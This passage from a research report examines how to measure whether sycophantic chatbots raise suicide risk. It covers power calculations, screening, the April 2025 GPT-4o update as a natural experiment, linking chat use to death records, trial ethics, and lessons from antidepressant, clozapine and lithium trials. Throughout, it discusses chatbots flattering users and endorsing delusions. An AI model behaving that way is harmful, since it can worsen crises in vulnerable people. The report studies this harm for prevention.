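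A study of only the vulnerable 1% would need to detect a ratio of 3, which requires 27 suicides by Schoenfeld's formula. At an average rate of 280 per 100,000 across the two groups, that many would occur in about 10,000 person-years. The formula underestimates the number needed for such a large effect, and correcting for this raises the requirement to 35 suicides and 12,500 person-years. A study of all users would still need almost 500 times as much follow-up.

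These figures assume that researchers can identify the 1% of users who are vulnerable. Suppose they use a screening test that flags 80% of vulnerable users but also 5% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 8,000 vulnerable people and 49,500 others, so only 14% of those flagged would be vulnerable.

| Participants | Ratio | Suicides needed | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1.2 | 945 | 6.1 million |
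| Users flagged by the screening test | 2.3 | 47 | 94,000 |
| Only the vulnerable 1% | 3.0 | 27 | 10,000 |

Imperfect screening therefore loses most of the advantage of perfect screening, but it still reduces the follow-up by a factor of 65 compared with studying all users.

Researchers could screen people through their medical records or their chats. In Lagerberg and colleagues' study, SSRI users had a suicide rate of 68.7 per 100,000 person-years, compared with 15.9 in the Swedish population, so researchers could use prescription records alone to find a group at more than four times the average risk. Screening chats could identify people who have never seen a doctor, but would miss those who hide their suicidal thoughts. It could also bias the results if people had already used the chatbots being compared, because a sycophantic chatbot may encourage people to disclose more. Researchers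 should therefore screen people before assigning them to a chatbot.

Enrichment also makes the result less general. Suppose sycophancy tripled the risk in the vulnerable 1% and raised everyone else's by 22%. Among a million users, each group would have roughly 28 extra deaths a year, so a study of only the vulnerable group would miss about half of the harm.

Researchers may also choose the wrong group. *Effect of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor treatment following diagnosis of depression* followed 162,267 people and found more suicidal behaviour after people started an SSRI, with a ratio of 2.90 at ages 6 to 17 and 1.59 at ages 18 to 24. Among people with a history of suicidal behaviour, whose absolute risk was higher, it found no evidence of a difference. A study that had recruited only people with such a history could have missed the increase among the young. (Whether the drugs caused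 that increase is a separate question.)

Recruiting only people with an established psychotic illness would create a similar difficulty. It would exclude most of the AI psychosis patients in the Vanderbilt study because they were in their first episode.

### The April 2025 update as a natural experiment

A natural experiment is a change that researchers did not make but can study. OpenAI's release and withdrawal of a sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 looks like an unusually good one because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. At the world suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000 people per year, about 490 of those users would die by suicide in four days.

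If researchers knew the usual rate exactly from many other weeks, only the 490 deaths would contribute chance error, and the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio would be $1/\sqrt{490}$, or 0.045. For 80% power, the true logarithm would have to be 2.80 times the standard error, or about 0.127, which corresponds to a rise of about 13%. Researchers could detect that rise only if they linked every death to a ChatGPT account, every user had the update for all four days, and the effect were immediate.

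Nobody appears to have linked suicide deaths to records of ChatGPT use. Without linkage, researchers can only look for a rise in the total number of suicides. About 535 people die by suicide in the United States in an average four-day period. Suppose a fifth of them, 107, used ChatGPT. If researchers could identify those 107, they could detect a rise of about 31% in users' risk. If they could count only the total, users' risk would have to rise by about 60% before the extra deaths stood out from ordinary variation. Linkage would therefore improve precision as much as observing five times as many people.

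Collecting more unlinked data would not solve the problem, because national suicide rates also change for other reasons. The US rate fell by about 3% between 2023 and 2024. If a fifth of the people who die by suicide are ChatGPT users, a 15% change in suicides among them would also change the national total by 3%. Linked data would let researchers compare users who had different models on the same dates.

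Total exposure was also much less than four full days for each of the 500 million users, because OpenAI released and withdrew the update gradually. The 500 million figure counts people who used ChatGPT at some point in a week, and some of them would not have opened it while the update was live. If actual exposure was half of what was assumed, the suicide rate among exposed people would have to rise by more than a quarter to raise the overall rate by 13%.

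An effect that took time to appear would be even harder to detect. A 13% rise over the four days is about 64 extra deaths. If these were spread over the next three months, they would add only 0.6% to the roughly 11,000 other suicides among the same users. Even with perfect linkage, researchers could reliably detect only a rise of about 2.7% or more.

Natural experiments without linkage can lead to years of argument, as happened with the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why*, which depicts a girl's suicide. Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues reported a rise in suicides among American boys aged 10 to 17 after the series was released in 2017. In *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, Romer (2020) used the same data but adjusted for national trends and the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other. He found that the increase among boys in April, when the series came out, was no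 greater than the increase in March.

Bridge and colleagues replied that advertising before the release could explain the earlier rise. Romer rejected this in *Reanalysis of the effects of “13 Reasons Why”* (2020), partly because the increase appeared only among boys, although the story centres on a girl. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality* reports that other researchers counted 264 suicides among people under 30 in Ontario in the nine months after the release, 40 more than expected. These studies compared suicide counts or rates over time without knowing whether the people who died had watched the series. With viewing records, researchers could have checked whether the excess occurred among viewers.

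A company could learn much more from its next update by releasing it to randomly chosen groups of users over several months and recording who received it when. Users still waiting for the update would be the comparison group on the same dates, so national trends and news coverage would affect both groups.

### Linking chatbot use to health records

Lagerberg and colleagues used personal identification numbers to link Sweden's national registers of prescriptions, hospital care and deaths. An ethics committee approved the study, and Swedish law did not require individual consent. A chatbot company has no such number for most users, and may have only an email address. In the United States, researchers can search the National Death Index using details such as names and dates of birth, but they would first have to collect those details from users.

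Linkage doesn't require anyone to read conversations if the exposure is the model version or the assigned variant. The company could give a trusted intermediary each user's identity with a random code, and give the researchers the same code with the dates the user had each model. The intermediary would match identities to death records and send the researchers only the code, date and cause of death. The researchers would not see names, and the company would not learn who had died. Morrin and colleagues recommend similar safeguards, including separate storage of identifiers, secure research environments and strict access controls.

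Chat logs are harder to protect. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), which used donated chatbot histories, warns that long histories may identify a person even after researchers remove direct identifiers. Someone's death date and a few details about their job and family could identify them.

Requiring consent makes the sample smaller and less representative. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 users of the companion service Character.AI, and only 237 (21%) shared chat histories. If the same share joined a linked study, researchers would have to invite about 5.2 million people to enroll 1.1 million. If users consent before random assignment, refusals make the result less general but do not bias the comparison between the groups.

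Several transcript projects began or expanded in 2025 and 2026. SPIRALS, a group of researchers from Stanford and other universities, invites people who have had harmful experiences with chatbots to describe them and, if they wish, donate transcripts. Moore and colleagues recruited some of their 19 participants as volunteers from September 2025 to January 2026 and found others through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people harmed by chatbots. The Human Line Project had collected almost 450 stories by June 2026, according to Mills Rodrigo.

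These collections can show how a harmful conversation develops but not how often harm occurs, because they start with people who report harm and do not count the wider group of users those people came from. Larger collections have other gaps. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 donated transcripts from the companion services Replika and Character.AI, but only 145 remained after the researchers removed unsuitable ones. The transcripts also did not record how users or companies had configured the chatbots, so a study of sycophancy could not reliably classify them by exposure.

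The project closest to a linked study is a collaboration between UCSF and Stanford. López González describes it as one of the first to review the chat logs of patients with mental illness and compare them with treatment records. Sarma hopes it will identify markers of an approaching crisis. It could also help establish whether heavy chatbot use came before or after the first symptoms.

Morrin and colleagues propose a broader system in which clinicians report suspected cases, patients donate transcripts, and researchers link these to hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm. To estimate a rate, researchers would also need to know how many people used each model without becoming ill. Only the companies have that information for all their users.

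Some companies already link chats and medical records for other purposes. Medical Economics (2026) describes a Health section in ChatGPT that can connect to a user's electronic health records and keeps its own chat history. Broderick (2026), in *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*, reports that healthcare organisations can also connect ChatGPT to patient records. These products show that the technical obstacles can be overcome, but someone who agrees to let a chatbot explain a blood test has not agreed to take part in research on suicide. People who connect their records may also differ from other users, and a connected record may not show that its owner has died. Ajunwa, Parikh and Cohen (2026), in *When Patients Share Everything With an AI Chatbot*, list privacy violations and discrimination among the risks of uploading health records.

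### Assigning people to a sycophantic chatbot

Random assignment gives the best evidence, but assigning people to a sycophantic chatbot could cause suicides. If sycophancy raises the suicide rate by half, a one-year trial with 1.1 million users would have about 115 suicides in the sycophantic group instead of 77, so the assignment would cause about 38 deaths. The enriched trial of 10,000 people would cause about 14 deaths, but among fewer than 5,000 people in the sycophantic group. Each person's extra risk would be about 1 in 360, compared with 1 in 14,000 in the larger trial. An ethics committee would be unlikely to approve either trial if the sycophantic variant's only purpose were to test whether it harms people.

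The trial is easier to defend if a company already gives everyone the more sycophantic version and switches a randomly chosen half to a less sycophantic one. The statistical comparison would be the same, but nobody would receive a version that researchers thought more dangerous than the existing one. If sycophancy raises the suicide rate by half, the larger trial would prevent about 38 deaths. However, the company would need a good reason not to give everyone the safer version immediately, and that reason would weaken as evidence of harm accumulated. An independent committee should therefore monitor deaths and have the power to end the trial.

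Morrin and colleagues suggest supervised, low-risk experiments that vary a chatbot's sycophancy with consenting participants. These could measure changes in certainty or mood but would be far too small to detect an effect on suicide. *Remembering Is Not Enough* tested chatbots on simulated users in crisis, which avoided inducing crises in real people but cannot show how a chatbot's reply affects a person's risk.

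Any study that monitors chats will find people in danger, and the researchers must try to help them. Companies may intervene as well. According to Moore and colleagues, OpenAI announced in August 2025 that ChatGPT would refer people to crisis services and send some conversations to human reviewers. A successful intervention prevents a suicide that the study would otherwise have counted.

If interventions prevented 30% of suicides in both groups, the ratio would not change, but detecting a ratio of 1.5 would take about 1.6 million person-years instead of 1.1 million. The problem is more serious if interventions prevent a larger share of suicides in one group than in the other. Suppose that users disclose more to the sycophantic chatbot, so interventions prevent 40% of suicides in that group and only 10% in the other. The rates of 21 and 14 per 100,000 would both fall to 12.6, and the study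 would find no difference even though sycophancy had caused more crises.

Researchers should apply the same intervention rules to both groups, record every intervention, and count medically serious suicide attempts and emergency admissions as well as deaths. They should not count each intervention as a prevented suicide, because most people who receive crisis help would have survived without it.

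## Interpreting a study with few events or none

Even an efficient study may record only a handful of suicides, or none. In a small study, a null result is usually not proof of safety, and a significant result is usually not proof of serious harm, although readers tend to treat them that way.

### What an empty result rules out

Suppose researchers follow 10,000 users of a sycophantic chatbot for a year and none of them dies by suicide. The observed rate is zero, but the true rate certainly isn't. To find out how high it could be, researchers calculate how likely an empty result would be at different rates. If each user has a probability $p$ of dying by suicide during the year, the probability that none of $n$ users does so is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-np}$ when $p$ is small. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for $p$:

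$$e^{-np} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad np = \ln 20 \approx 3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of the $n$ users in a study has an event, the upper 95% confidence limit on the risk is about 3/$n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported no deaths among their patients. For 10,000 users the limit is 30 per 100,000, about twice the US suicide rate. Bland, in *Detecting a single event*, uses a stricter two-sided limit of about 3.7/$n$, which gives 37 per 100,000 for the same number of users.

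At the ordinary rate of 14 per 100,000, a study of this size would have about a 25% chance of seeing no suicides. If the chatbot doubled the rate, the chance would still be 6%. By Bland's method, researchers would need about 16,400 users to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one suicide in a year at the ordinary rate. Among 100,000 users, the chance of no suicides in a year is less than one in a million, so if a study that large found none, it would be more likely that researchers had missed deaths than that none had occurred.

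The rule gives an upper limit for the suicide rate but not for the rate ratio. If a comparison group of 10,000 users also had no suicides, the ratio could be anything.

Suicide research often records no suicide deaths. *Effectiveness and gender-tailoring of suicide prevention interventions for men* (Shi, Sutori and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 articles. Only one study had assessed suicide deaths, and none had occurred. The largest randomised trial in the review had 478 men. At the US male suicide rate, a group that size would have about 0.1 suicide deaths in a year.

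An upper limit can also be far above the best estimate of the risk. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) describe a new contrast agent for medical imaging that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, although the known risk with the old agent was 0.15%. They prefer a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a prior that describes how plausible each value was before the study. With a prior centred on the old agent's risk, the estimate for the new agent was 0.022%, with a 95% chance that the true risk was below 0.11%.

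The same method shows how little the chatbot study with no suicides adds. Suppose researchers were already 90% sure that the suicide rate was between 7 and 23 per 100,000. That is about as much information as eight suicides in 57,000 person-years would provide. After another 10,000 person-years without a suicide, their 90% range would be 6 to 20.

### Why a significant result from a small study misleads

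Suppose that sycophancy raises the suicide rate by 20%, and that researchers compare two groups of about 143,000 users for a year. They should expect about 24 suicides in the sycophantic group and 20 in the other. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates is $\sqrt{1/24 + 1/20}$, or 0.30. An increase is statistically significant only if the logarithm is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero, which requires an observed ratio of at least 1.8. The study therefore has only about 9% power.

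If the study produces a significant result, the estimate must therefore either be far too high or point the wrong way, since an observed ratio below 0.55 would also be significant. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) proposes a measure of each error. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of significant estimates divided by the true effect. The Type S error rate is the share of significant estimates that have the wrong sign. The table gives both for a true ratio of 1.2, with sizes averaged on the logarithmic scale.

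| Suicides expected | Power | Smallest significant ratio | Typical significant ratio | Exaggeration | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 9% | 1.81 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 5.6% |
| 200 | 25% | 1.32 | 1.44 | 2.0 | 0.2% |
| 945 | 80% | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.1 | Almost never |

In the smallest study, a significant result would typically suggest that sycophancy doubles the suicide rate, and about one significant result in 18 would suggest that it lowers the rate. Gelman and Carlin examine a worse case, a published report that women's voting preferences differed by 17 percentage points between phases of the menstrual cycle. If the true difference were 2 points, which they considered a generous guess, the study would have had 6% power, significant results would exaggerate the difference 9.7-fold, and 24% of them would have the wrong sign.

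*The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates the median power of randomised trials at 13%, which implies that statistically significant results typically exaggerate the true effect by a factor of 2.9.

*Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* describes it as a fallacy to think that an effect is especially likely to be real because it was strong enough to show up in such a weak study. Suppose half of the chatbot traits researchers test have a ratio of 1.2 and half have no effect. With 9% power, about 35% of the significant results would come from traits with no effect. If only one trait in ten had an effect, the figure would be about 83%.

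An inflated estimate can also make the study's power look higher than it was. If the researchers calculated power from an observed ratio of 2.1, they would get about 69% instead of 9%. Gelman and Carlin therefore insist that the assumed effect come from evidence outside the study. That is difficult here because nobody has a good estimate for chatbots and suicide, but researchers can instead repeat the calculation for several plausible ratios.

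An overestimate can also leave the next study underpowered. A team that used Schoenfeld's formula to plan a replication around a ratio of 2.1 would design it to observe only 57 suicides. If the true ratio were 1.2, the replication would have about 11% power and would probably find no statistically significant association. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes the same sequence in drug research, where readers conclude that the first result failed to replicate when the original estimate was too large.

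Statisticians disagree about how best to express the problem. Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026), in *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, object that the exaggeration ratio ignores signs, so it exceeds 1 even when researchers report every result. Keeping the signs lowers the ratio from 4.0 to 3.6 for the smallest study in the table. In their simulations with 10% power, 92% of significant estimates in the right direction were still more than twice the true value. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* recommends instead reporting the smallest effect that could have been significant. For the same study, that effect is 1.8, which is enough to warn readers, and calculating it requires no guess about the true effect.

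### What exact tests, penalised regression and priors can repair

Ordinary significance tests rely on approximations that can fail when there are few events. An exact test counts the possible outcomes instead, as in the earlier coin-toss example. If six suicides occur in two equal groups and sycophancy has no effect, the chance that all six fall in the same group is $2 \times (1/2)^6$, or 3.1%. With five suicides the chance is 6.3%, so a split of 5 to 0 is not significant at the 5% level. Beasley and Tamura get nearly the same values with Fisher's exact test. An exact test keeps the false positive rate below 5%, but the estimate is still imprecise when there are so few events. For a split of 6 to 0, the exact 95% interval for the ratio of the two groups' suicide rates runs from 1.2 to infinity.

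Adjusting for age, sex and illness can also inflate an estimate. Greenland, Mansournia and Altman (2016), in *Sparse data bias*, explain that ordinary regression exaggerates effects when some combinations of exposure, outcome and other variables contain few people, even in a large dataset. In one study of joint replacement patients, 120 of whom were admitted to intensive care, the odds ratio for smoking rose from 10.6 to 65 after adjustment for 12 variables. An odds ratio that moves further from 1 with each added variable is a warning sign of this bias.

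Penalised regression pulls extreme ratio estimates towards 1. It is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis with a prior centred on no effect. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, it amounts to adding the same number of imaginary suicides to each. The table shows the estimated ratio for three possible results.

| Range assumed to contain the true ratio (95% sure) | Suicides added to each group | 6 v 0 | 30 v 15 | 120 v 80 |
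|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 0 | Infinite | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 1/648 to 648 (Firth's method) | 0.5 | 13 | 1.97 | 1.50 |
| 1/39 to 39 | 1 | 7 | 1.94 | 1.49 |
| 1/4 to 4 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.77 | 1.47 |
| 2/3 to 1.5 | about 47 | 1.1 | 1.24 | 1.31 |

Firth's method, a common default, makes almost no assumptions about the effect and corrects the estimate only a little. The last prior, which treats a large average effect as unlikely, almost removes the apparent doubling in the middle result. If sycophancy really doubled the suicide rate, this prior would hide most of the harm. With 200 suicides, the first four rows give nearly the same result, but the strongest prior still changes it noticeably.

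In *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets*, Gosho, Ohigashi and colleagues (2023) found the same trade-off in simulations. With five events among 100 people and no true effect, Firth's method gave an average odds ratio of 4.9 and the exact method 4.1, while one Bayesian method gave 1.3. But when the true odds ratio was 4, that Bayesian method gave only 1.7. When they applied eight methods to real data on 17 newborn deaths, the adjusted odds ratio for excess amniotic fluid ranged from 5.5 to 62. They recommend reporting results under several priors, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the prior.

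Companies could base their priors on past experiments. According to *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026), a well-fitted prior automatically corrects exaggerated estimates, but a poorly chosen one can leave the exaggeration in place or make it worse. A prior based on how earlier product changes affected clicks would be a poor choice for estimating effects on suicide.

None of these methods can correct for illness that led people to choose a particular chatbot, for misclassified exposure or for deaths missing from the records.

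### Pooling several small studies

Meta-analysis combines estimates from several studies. About 22 studies with 44 suicides each would provide the 945 suicides needed to detect a ratio of 1.2, but only about two of them would be statistically significant on their own. If journals published only those two, the pooled ratio would probably be about 2. Pooling reduces chance error only if researchers can obtain every study, including those with no events.

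Empty groups cause technical problems, which Beasley and Tamura say arose in analyses of suicidal behaviour in trials of the antidepressant fluoxetine. Suppose researchers have three chatbot studies with equal groups:

| Study | Users per group | Suicides, more sycophantic | Suicides, less sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 10,000 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

The ratio in study B is infinite. A common remedy is to add a small number to both counts, but the result depends on the number chosen. Adding 0.5 gives a ratio of 5, while adding 0.1 gives 21. An exact method needs no added number. It uses the split of all nine suicides, 7 to 2, which gives a ratio of 3.5 with an interval from about 0.7 to 35.

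Study C contributes nothing to that ratio, and standard methods leave it out. Beasley and Tamura object that this discards meaningful data, but their objection applies mainly to absolute risk. The more sycophantic chatbots seem to cause 17 extra suicides per 100,000 users if we leave out study C, and 12.5 if we include it. Researchers should report the difference in rates as well as the ratio, and include studies with no events when calculating the difference.

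Adding up the raw counts works here only because the groups are equal in size within each study. Suppose one study follows 9,000 exposed and 1,000 unexposed psychiatric patients, with 18 and 2 suicides. Another follows 10,000 exposed and 90,000 unexposed ordinary users, with 1 and 9 suicides. Neither study shows an effect, but the combined counts give a ratio of about 8, because most of the exposed suicides come from the high-risk study. Meta-analysts avoid this by comparing groups within each study before combining the results.

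Studies may also differ in length. Ellis (2021), in *Statistical Methods for the meta-analysis paper by Itzhaky et al*, converts the results of self-harm trials in adolescents to annual figures by assuming that each group has a constant rate. If 60% of participants harm themselves within six months, then at a constant rate 40% of the remaining 40% would also get through the second half-year without self-harm, so the annual figure is 84%. Doubling the six-month figure would give an impossible 120%. The conversion would be wrong for a chatbot whose effect took months to appear.

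### Reporting the result

Before seeing any data, researchers should state the smallest effect that would matter. They should then report the confidence interval and compare it with that effect, instead of writing that they found "no effect". Suppose they chose a ratio of 1.1 and observed 24 suicides against 20. An adequate report could read:

The suicide rate was 1.2 times as high in the more sycophantic group (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). The results are compatible with a doubling of the rate or a reduction of about a third. With a baseline of 14 suicides per 100,000 users a year, that range is from about 5 fewer deaths to 16 more per 100,000 users a year. The study therefore does not establish whether the true rate ratio exceeds 1.1.

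Researchers could claim that any increase was too small to matter only if the whole interval lay below 1.1. With about 3,500 suicides split evenly, the interval would run from 0.94 to 1.07. To claim that the effect was large enough to matter, they would need an interval entirely above 1.1. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* likewise recommends testing against a minimum effect instead of zero.

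Researchers should also report how many comparisons they made. A study of five chatbot traits, three outcomes and four subgroups involves 60 comparisons. If no trait had any effect, about three comparisons would be significant by chance, and if the comparisons were independent, there would be a 95% chance of at least one significant result. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.08%. The study would then need about 426 suicides to detect a ratio of 1.5, instead of 191.

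It is usually better to choose one main comparison in advance, such as uncritical agreement and suicide among all users, and test it at the 5% significance level. Researchers can still report the other 59 comparisons, but as leads for later studies. A strict correction for multiple comparisons makes real harms easier to miss, so researchers should publish the uncorrected confidence intervals too.

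### Who should bear the burden of proof

A 5% increase in suicides among the users of a very popular chatbot could mean thousands of extra deaths a year, but researchers would need data on about 13,200 suicides to detect it reliably. Someone has to decide what companies should do until then. If critics must first produce a statistically significant result, the company usually won't have to change anything, whether or not its chatbot is dangerous.

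Part of the case for precaution is that the company chooses how its chatbot behaves and holds the usage records, while users bear the risk. There is a plausible mechanism for harm, and that harm could include deaths, which are irreversible. Making a chatbot less likely to endorse delusions seems to have few drawbacks, and the company can undo the change if it proves harmful.

Opponents can reply that the same reasoning would count against almost any trait, since no small study can rule out a 5% increase for warmth, humour or memory either. The benefit of making chatbots less agreeable is equally unproven. A less agreeable chatbot might drive away lonely people who benefit from it, and the interval from 0.66 to 2.17 includes a protective effect of sycophancy. Warnings about unproven harm could also scare people away from something that helps them.

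Beasley and Tamura argue that concluding a drug causes a side effect should take the same evidence as concluding that it works, normally two independent significant studies. They accept less evidence for listing a side effect on the drug's label. Requiring two significant studies before acting on chatbots would be unworkable if the studies were small. If each had 9% power to detect a real 20% increase, both would detect it less than 1% of the time.

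Assuming the worst is also unreliable. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule of three in comparisons can lead to incoherent decisions. Suppose an established sycophantic chatbot has a well-measured suicide rate of 14 per 100,000, and its less sycophantic replacement has had no suicides among 10,000 users. The rule of three gives the replacement an upper limit of 30 per 100,000. A regulator who compared that limit with 14 would keep the sycophantic chatbot because the replacement had less data.

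Winkler and colleagues give the example of a newborn who was the first to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her estimated chance of having the disorder was 1.8% using the rule of three for the false-positive rate, and 5.3% using their best estimate of that rate. The supposedly conservative figure therefore made the danger look smaller. They recommend using the full range of plausible values and their probabilities.

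In the earlier example of a chatbot with 1.2 billion users, a 5% increase meant 5,400 extra deaths a year. If a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that sycophancy has this effect, the expected toll is 1,080 deaths a year. If there is also a 10% chance that the less sycophantic replacement would raise the rate by 5%, its expected toll is 540, and the lower toll favours making the change. These probabilities are invented, and swapping them would reverse the conclusion, so the two sides need to argue about how likely each harm is and what drawbacks the remedy would have.

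On that basis, the case for a narrow, reversible change, such as training a chatbot not to endorse delusions, is much stronger than the case for withdrawing the chatbot. Introducing the change in randomised stages would begin to reduce the possible harm and provide some of the missing evidence.

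## How drug trials studied suicide risk with too few deaths

For decades, psychiatric researchers have had to rely on studies with between zero and eight suicides to judge whether antidepressants and a drug for quitting smoking cause suicidal behaviour, and whether clozapine and lithium prevent it. Each time they used a composite endpoint, which a participant reaches if any one of several events occurs, such as suicide, a suicide attempt or a hospital admission to prevent suicide.

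### Antidepressants in young people

In 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pooled 24 placebo-controlled trials of antidepressants in about 4,600 children and adolescents. None of the participants died by suicide, according to the Institute of Medicine's workshop summary *CNS Clinical Trials* (2010). This is unsurprising, because the US suicide rate at ages 5 to 17 was about 1.8 per 100,000 a year. Even if the participants had ten times that risk and every trial lasted 16 weeks, the expected number of suicides would be about 0.25.

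The FDA therefore counted suicidal thoughts and suicidal behaviour together. The trials were not designed to measure either, and the companies had described possible cases inconsistently in their side-effect reports. Specialists at Columbia University reclassified the reports without knowing which treatment each patient had received. They judged whether the patient had meant to die, so they could count an overdose as a suicide attempt even if the company had recorded it as accidental, and they could exclude self-injury without suicidal intent.

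The analysis counted 87 cases of suicidal thoughts or behaviour across 24 antidepressant trials. The odds were about twice as high on antidepressants as on placebo (odds ratio 2.0, 95% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.1), although only one trial had a significant result on its own. With equal groups, 87 cases give 80% power to detect an odds ratio of about 1.8. A true ratio of 1.5 would have had only an even chance of reaching significance, and only if the estimate came out above 1.5. The pooled estimate could therefore be somewhat too high.

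The FDA required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on antidepressant labels. The Pink Sheet's *Antidepressant pediatric risk re-examined* (2007) reports that the agency later extended the warning to all patients under 25.

Critics at the workshop doubted that the drugs caused the difference. Kelly Posner, who led the Columbia work, suggested that patients on antidepressants may have had more chances to mention suicidal thoughts because they were reporting side effects. This would explain the whole difference only if patients on the drugs mentioned such thoughts twice as often as equally suicidal patients on placebo.

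The statistician Robert Gibbons considered it a bigger problem that most of the trials had excluded patients at high risk of suicide. For example, an antidepressant could raise the number of suicidal events from 10 to 20 among 1,000 low-risk patients but lower it from 30 to 20 among 100 high-risk patients. A trial that excluded the high-risk patients would find that suicidal events doubled, although the total across both groups would stay at 40. Yao and McCall (2023), in *Designing Clinical Trials to Assess the Impact of Pharmacological Treatment*, cite a review of 64 antidepressant trials, of which 33 excluded suicidal patients, 30 did not mention suicide in their entry criteria and only one included patients at risk.

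The FDA's Tom Laughren replied that a case-control study had reached similar conclusions. HealthDay's *Antidepressants Do Raise Kids' Suicide Risk* (2006) reports that treated children in that study were 1.5 times as likely to attempt suicide as untreated ones and 15 times as likely to die by suicide, though the second figure was based on only eight suicides. A larger case-control study, with 10,500 people who had attempted suicide, found fewer attempts among people taking antidepressants after adjusting for the severity of their depression, but the risk was highest when treatment began. Sicker patients are more likely to get a prescription, and neither study could fully adjust for that.

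### Whether the warning cost lives

A warning can also cause harm if it stops people from getting a treatment that works. The Institute of Medicine cites a study by Gibbons and colleagues that found US antidepressant prescribing fell by 20% between 2003 and 2005, while the youth suicide rate rose by 14% between 2003 and 2004. Another study found that primary-care doctors diagnosed 44% fewer new cases of depression in young people.

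The boxed warning is hard to blame for the rise in suicides because the FDA announced it in October 2004, after most of that year's deaths had occurred. Earlier publicity could have contributed. British regulators had advised against most antidepressants for under-18s in 2003, and the FDA held a public meeting in February 2004, which Leslie, Newman and colleagues (2005) describe in *The Food and Drug Administration's Deliberations on Antidepressant Use in Pediatric Patients*.

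The effect on individuals would also have to be large. Suppose that 3% of young people would have taken antidepressants, and that a fifth of them, or 0.6% of all young people, stopped or never started. For this group alone to raise the national total by 14%, its suicide rate would have to rise by about 42 per 100,000 a year, or 23 times the average youth rate. That is conceivable for severely depressed teenagers. But national totals cannot show whether the young people who died were in this group, and the 2009 workshop did not settle the question. A public warning about sycophantic chatbots could lead to the same argument.

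### Clozapine and the InterSePT trial

The InterSePT trial tested whether clozapine prevents suicidal behaviour better than olanzapine; both drugs are antipsychotics. Anand (2012), in *Epidemiologic, Regulatory and Methodological Considerations in the Design of a Trial*, says that a trial with suicide as its endpoint would have needed more than 200,000 patients for five years. This seems too high. He also estimates that 0.4% to 0.8% of people with schizophrenia die by suicide each year. At those rates, Schoenfeld's formula gives roughly 11,000 to 22,000 patients for five years to detect a 25% reduction in suicides, which would still have been a very large trial.

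The researchers instead recruited 980 patients with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder who had recently attempted suicide, been hospitalized to prevent an attempt, or had serious suicidal thoughts. They counted suicide attempts (including fatal ones), hospital admissions to prevent suicide, and ratings that a patient's suicidality had become much worse. They expected 45% of patients on clozapine and 55% on olanzapine to have at least one of these events within two years, so they needed 381 events and about 900 patients.

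Meltzer, Alphs and colleagues (2003), in *Clozapine treatment for suicidality in schizophrenia*, report a hazard ratio of 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.97), or about a quarter less suicidal behaviour on clozapine. The individual events were:

| Patients with the event | Clozapine | Olanzapine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempt | 34 | 55 | 0.62 |
| Hospital admission to prevent suicide | 82 | 107 | 0.77 |
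| Death by suicide | 5 | 3 | 1.67 |

The 5 to 3 split in deaths does not show that clozapine increases suicide, because the exact 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.3 to 11. The fall in attempts is more informative, because attempts are closer to suicide than admissions are and depend less on a doctor's judgement.

Doctors knew which drug each patient was taking, and a doctor who trusted clozapine might have been slower to admit a patient on it. PsychiatryOnline reports that the FDA was significantly concerned about this possible bias, and about most patients also taking other psychiatric drugs. To limit the bias, an independent board reviewed files that concealed the drug and decided which events counted. This could prevent bias in how admissions were classified, but not in doctors' decisions about whom to admit.

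Doctors also had to intervene when patients were in danger, and did so for 155 patients on olanzapine and 118 on clozapine. If these interventions prevented attempts, the trial may have underestimated clozapine's advantage.

During the trial, the sponsor worried that participants were receiving so much care that too few events would occur, so it changed the main analysis. It submitted the change after closing the database but before analysing the results. Anand says that the sponsor had not seen the board's decisions, which makes the change less suspicious, but an analysis fixed at the start would have been more convincing. The FDA approved clozapine for reducing recurrent suicidal behaviour, which is a narrower claim than preventing suicide.

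### Lithium and the Veterans Affairs trial

Lithium had a stronger reputation for preventing suicide, based on very few deaths. *Effectiveness of lithium in subjects with treatment-resistant depression and suicide risk* cites a review of 48 trials in which the odds of suicide were 87% lower on lithium than on placebo (odds ratio 0.13, interval 0.03 to 0.66). The effect on self-harm was unclear (0.60, interval 0.27 to 1.32). *Suicide risk in Veterans Health Administration patients with mental health diagnoses* notes that comparisons with other drugs included just four suicides on lithium and nine on the alternatives. Nabi, Stansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of lithium on suicide and suicidal behaviour*, add that earlier reviews left out relevant data because rare events are difficult to pool.

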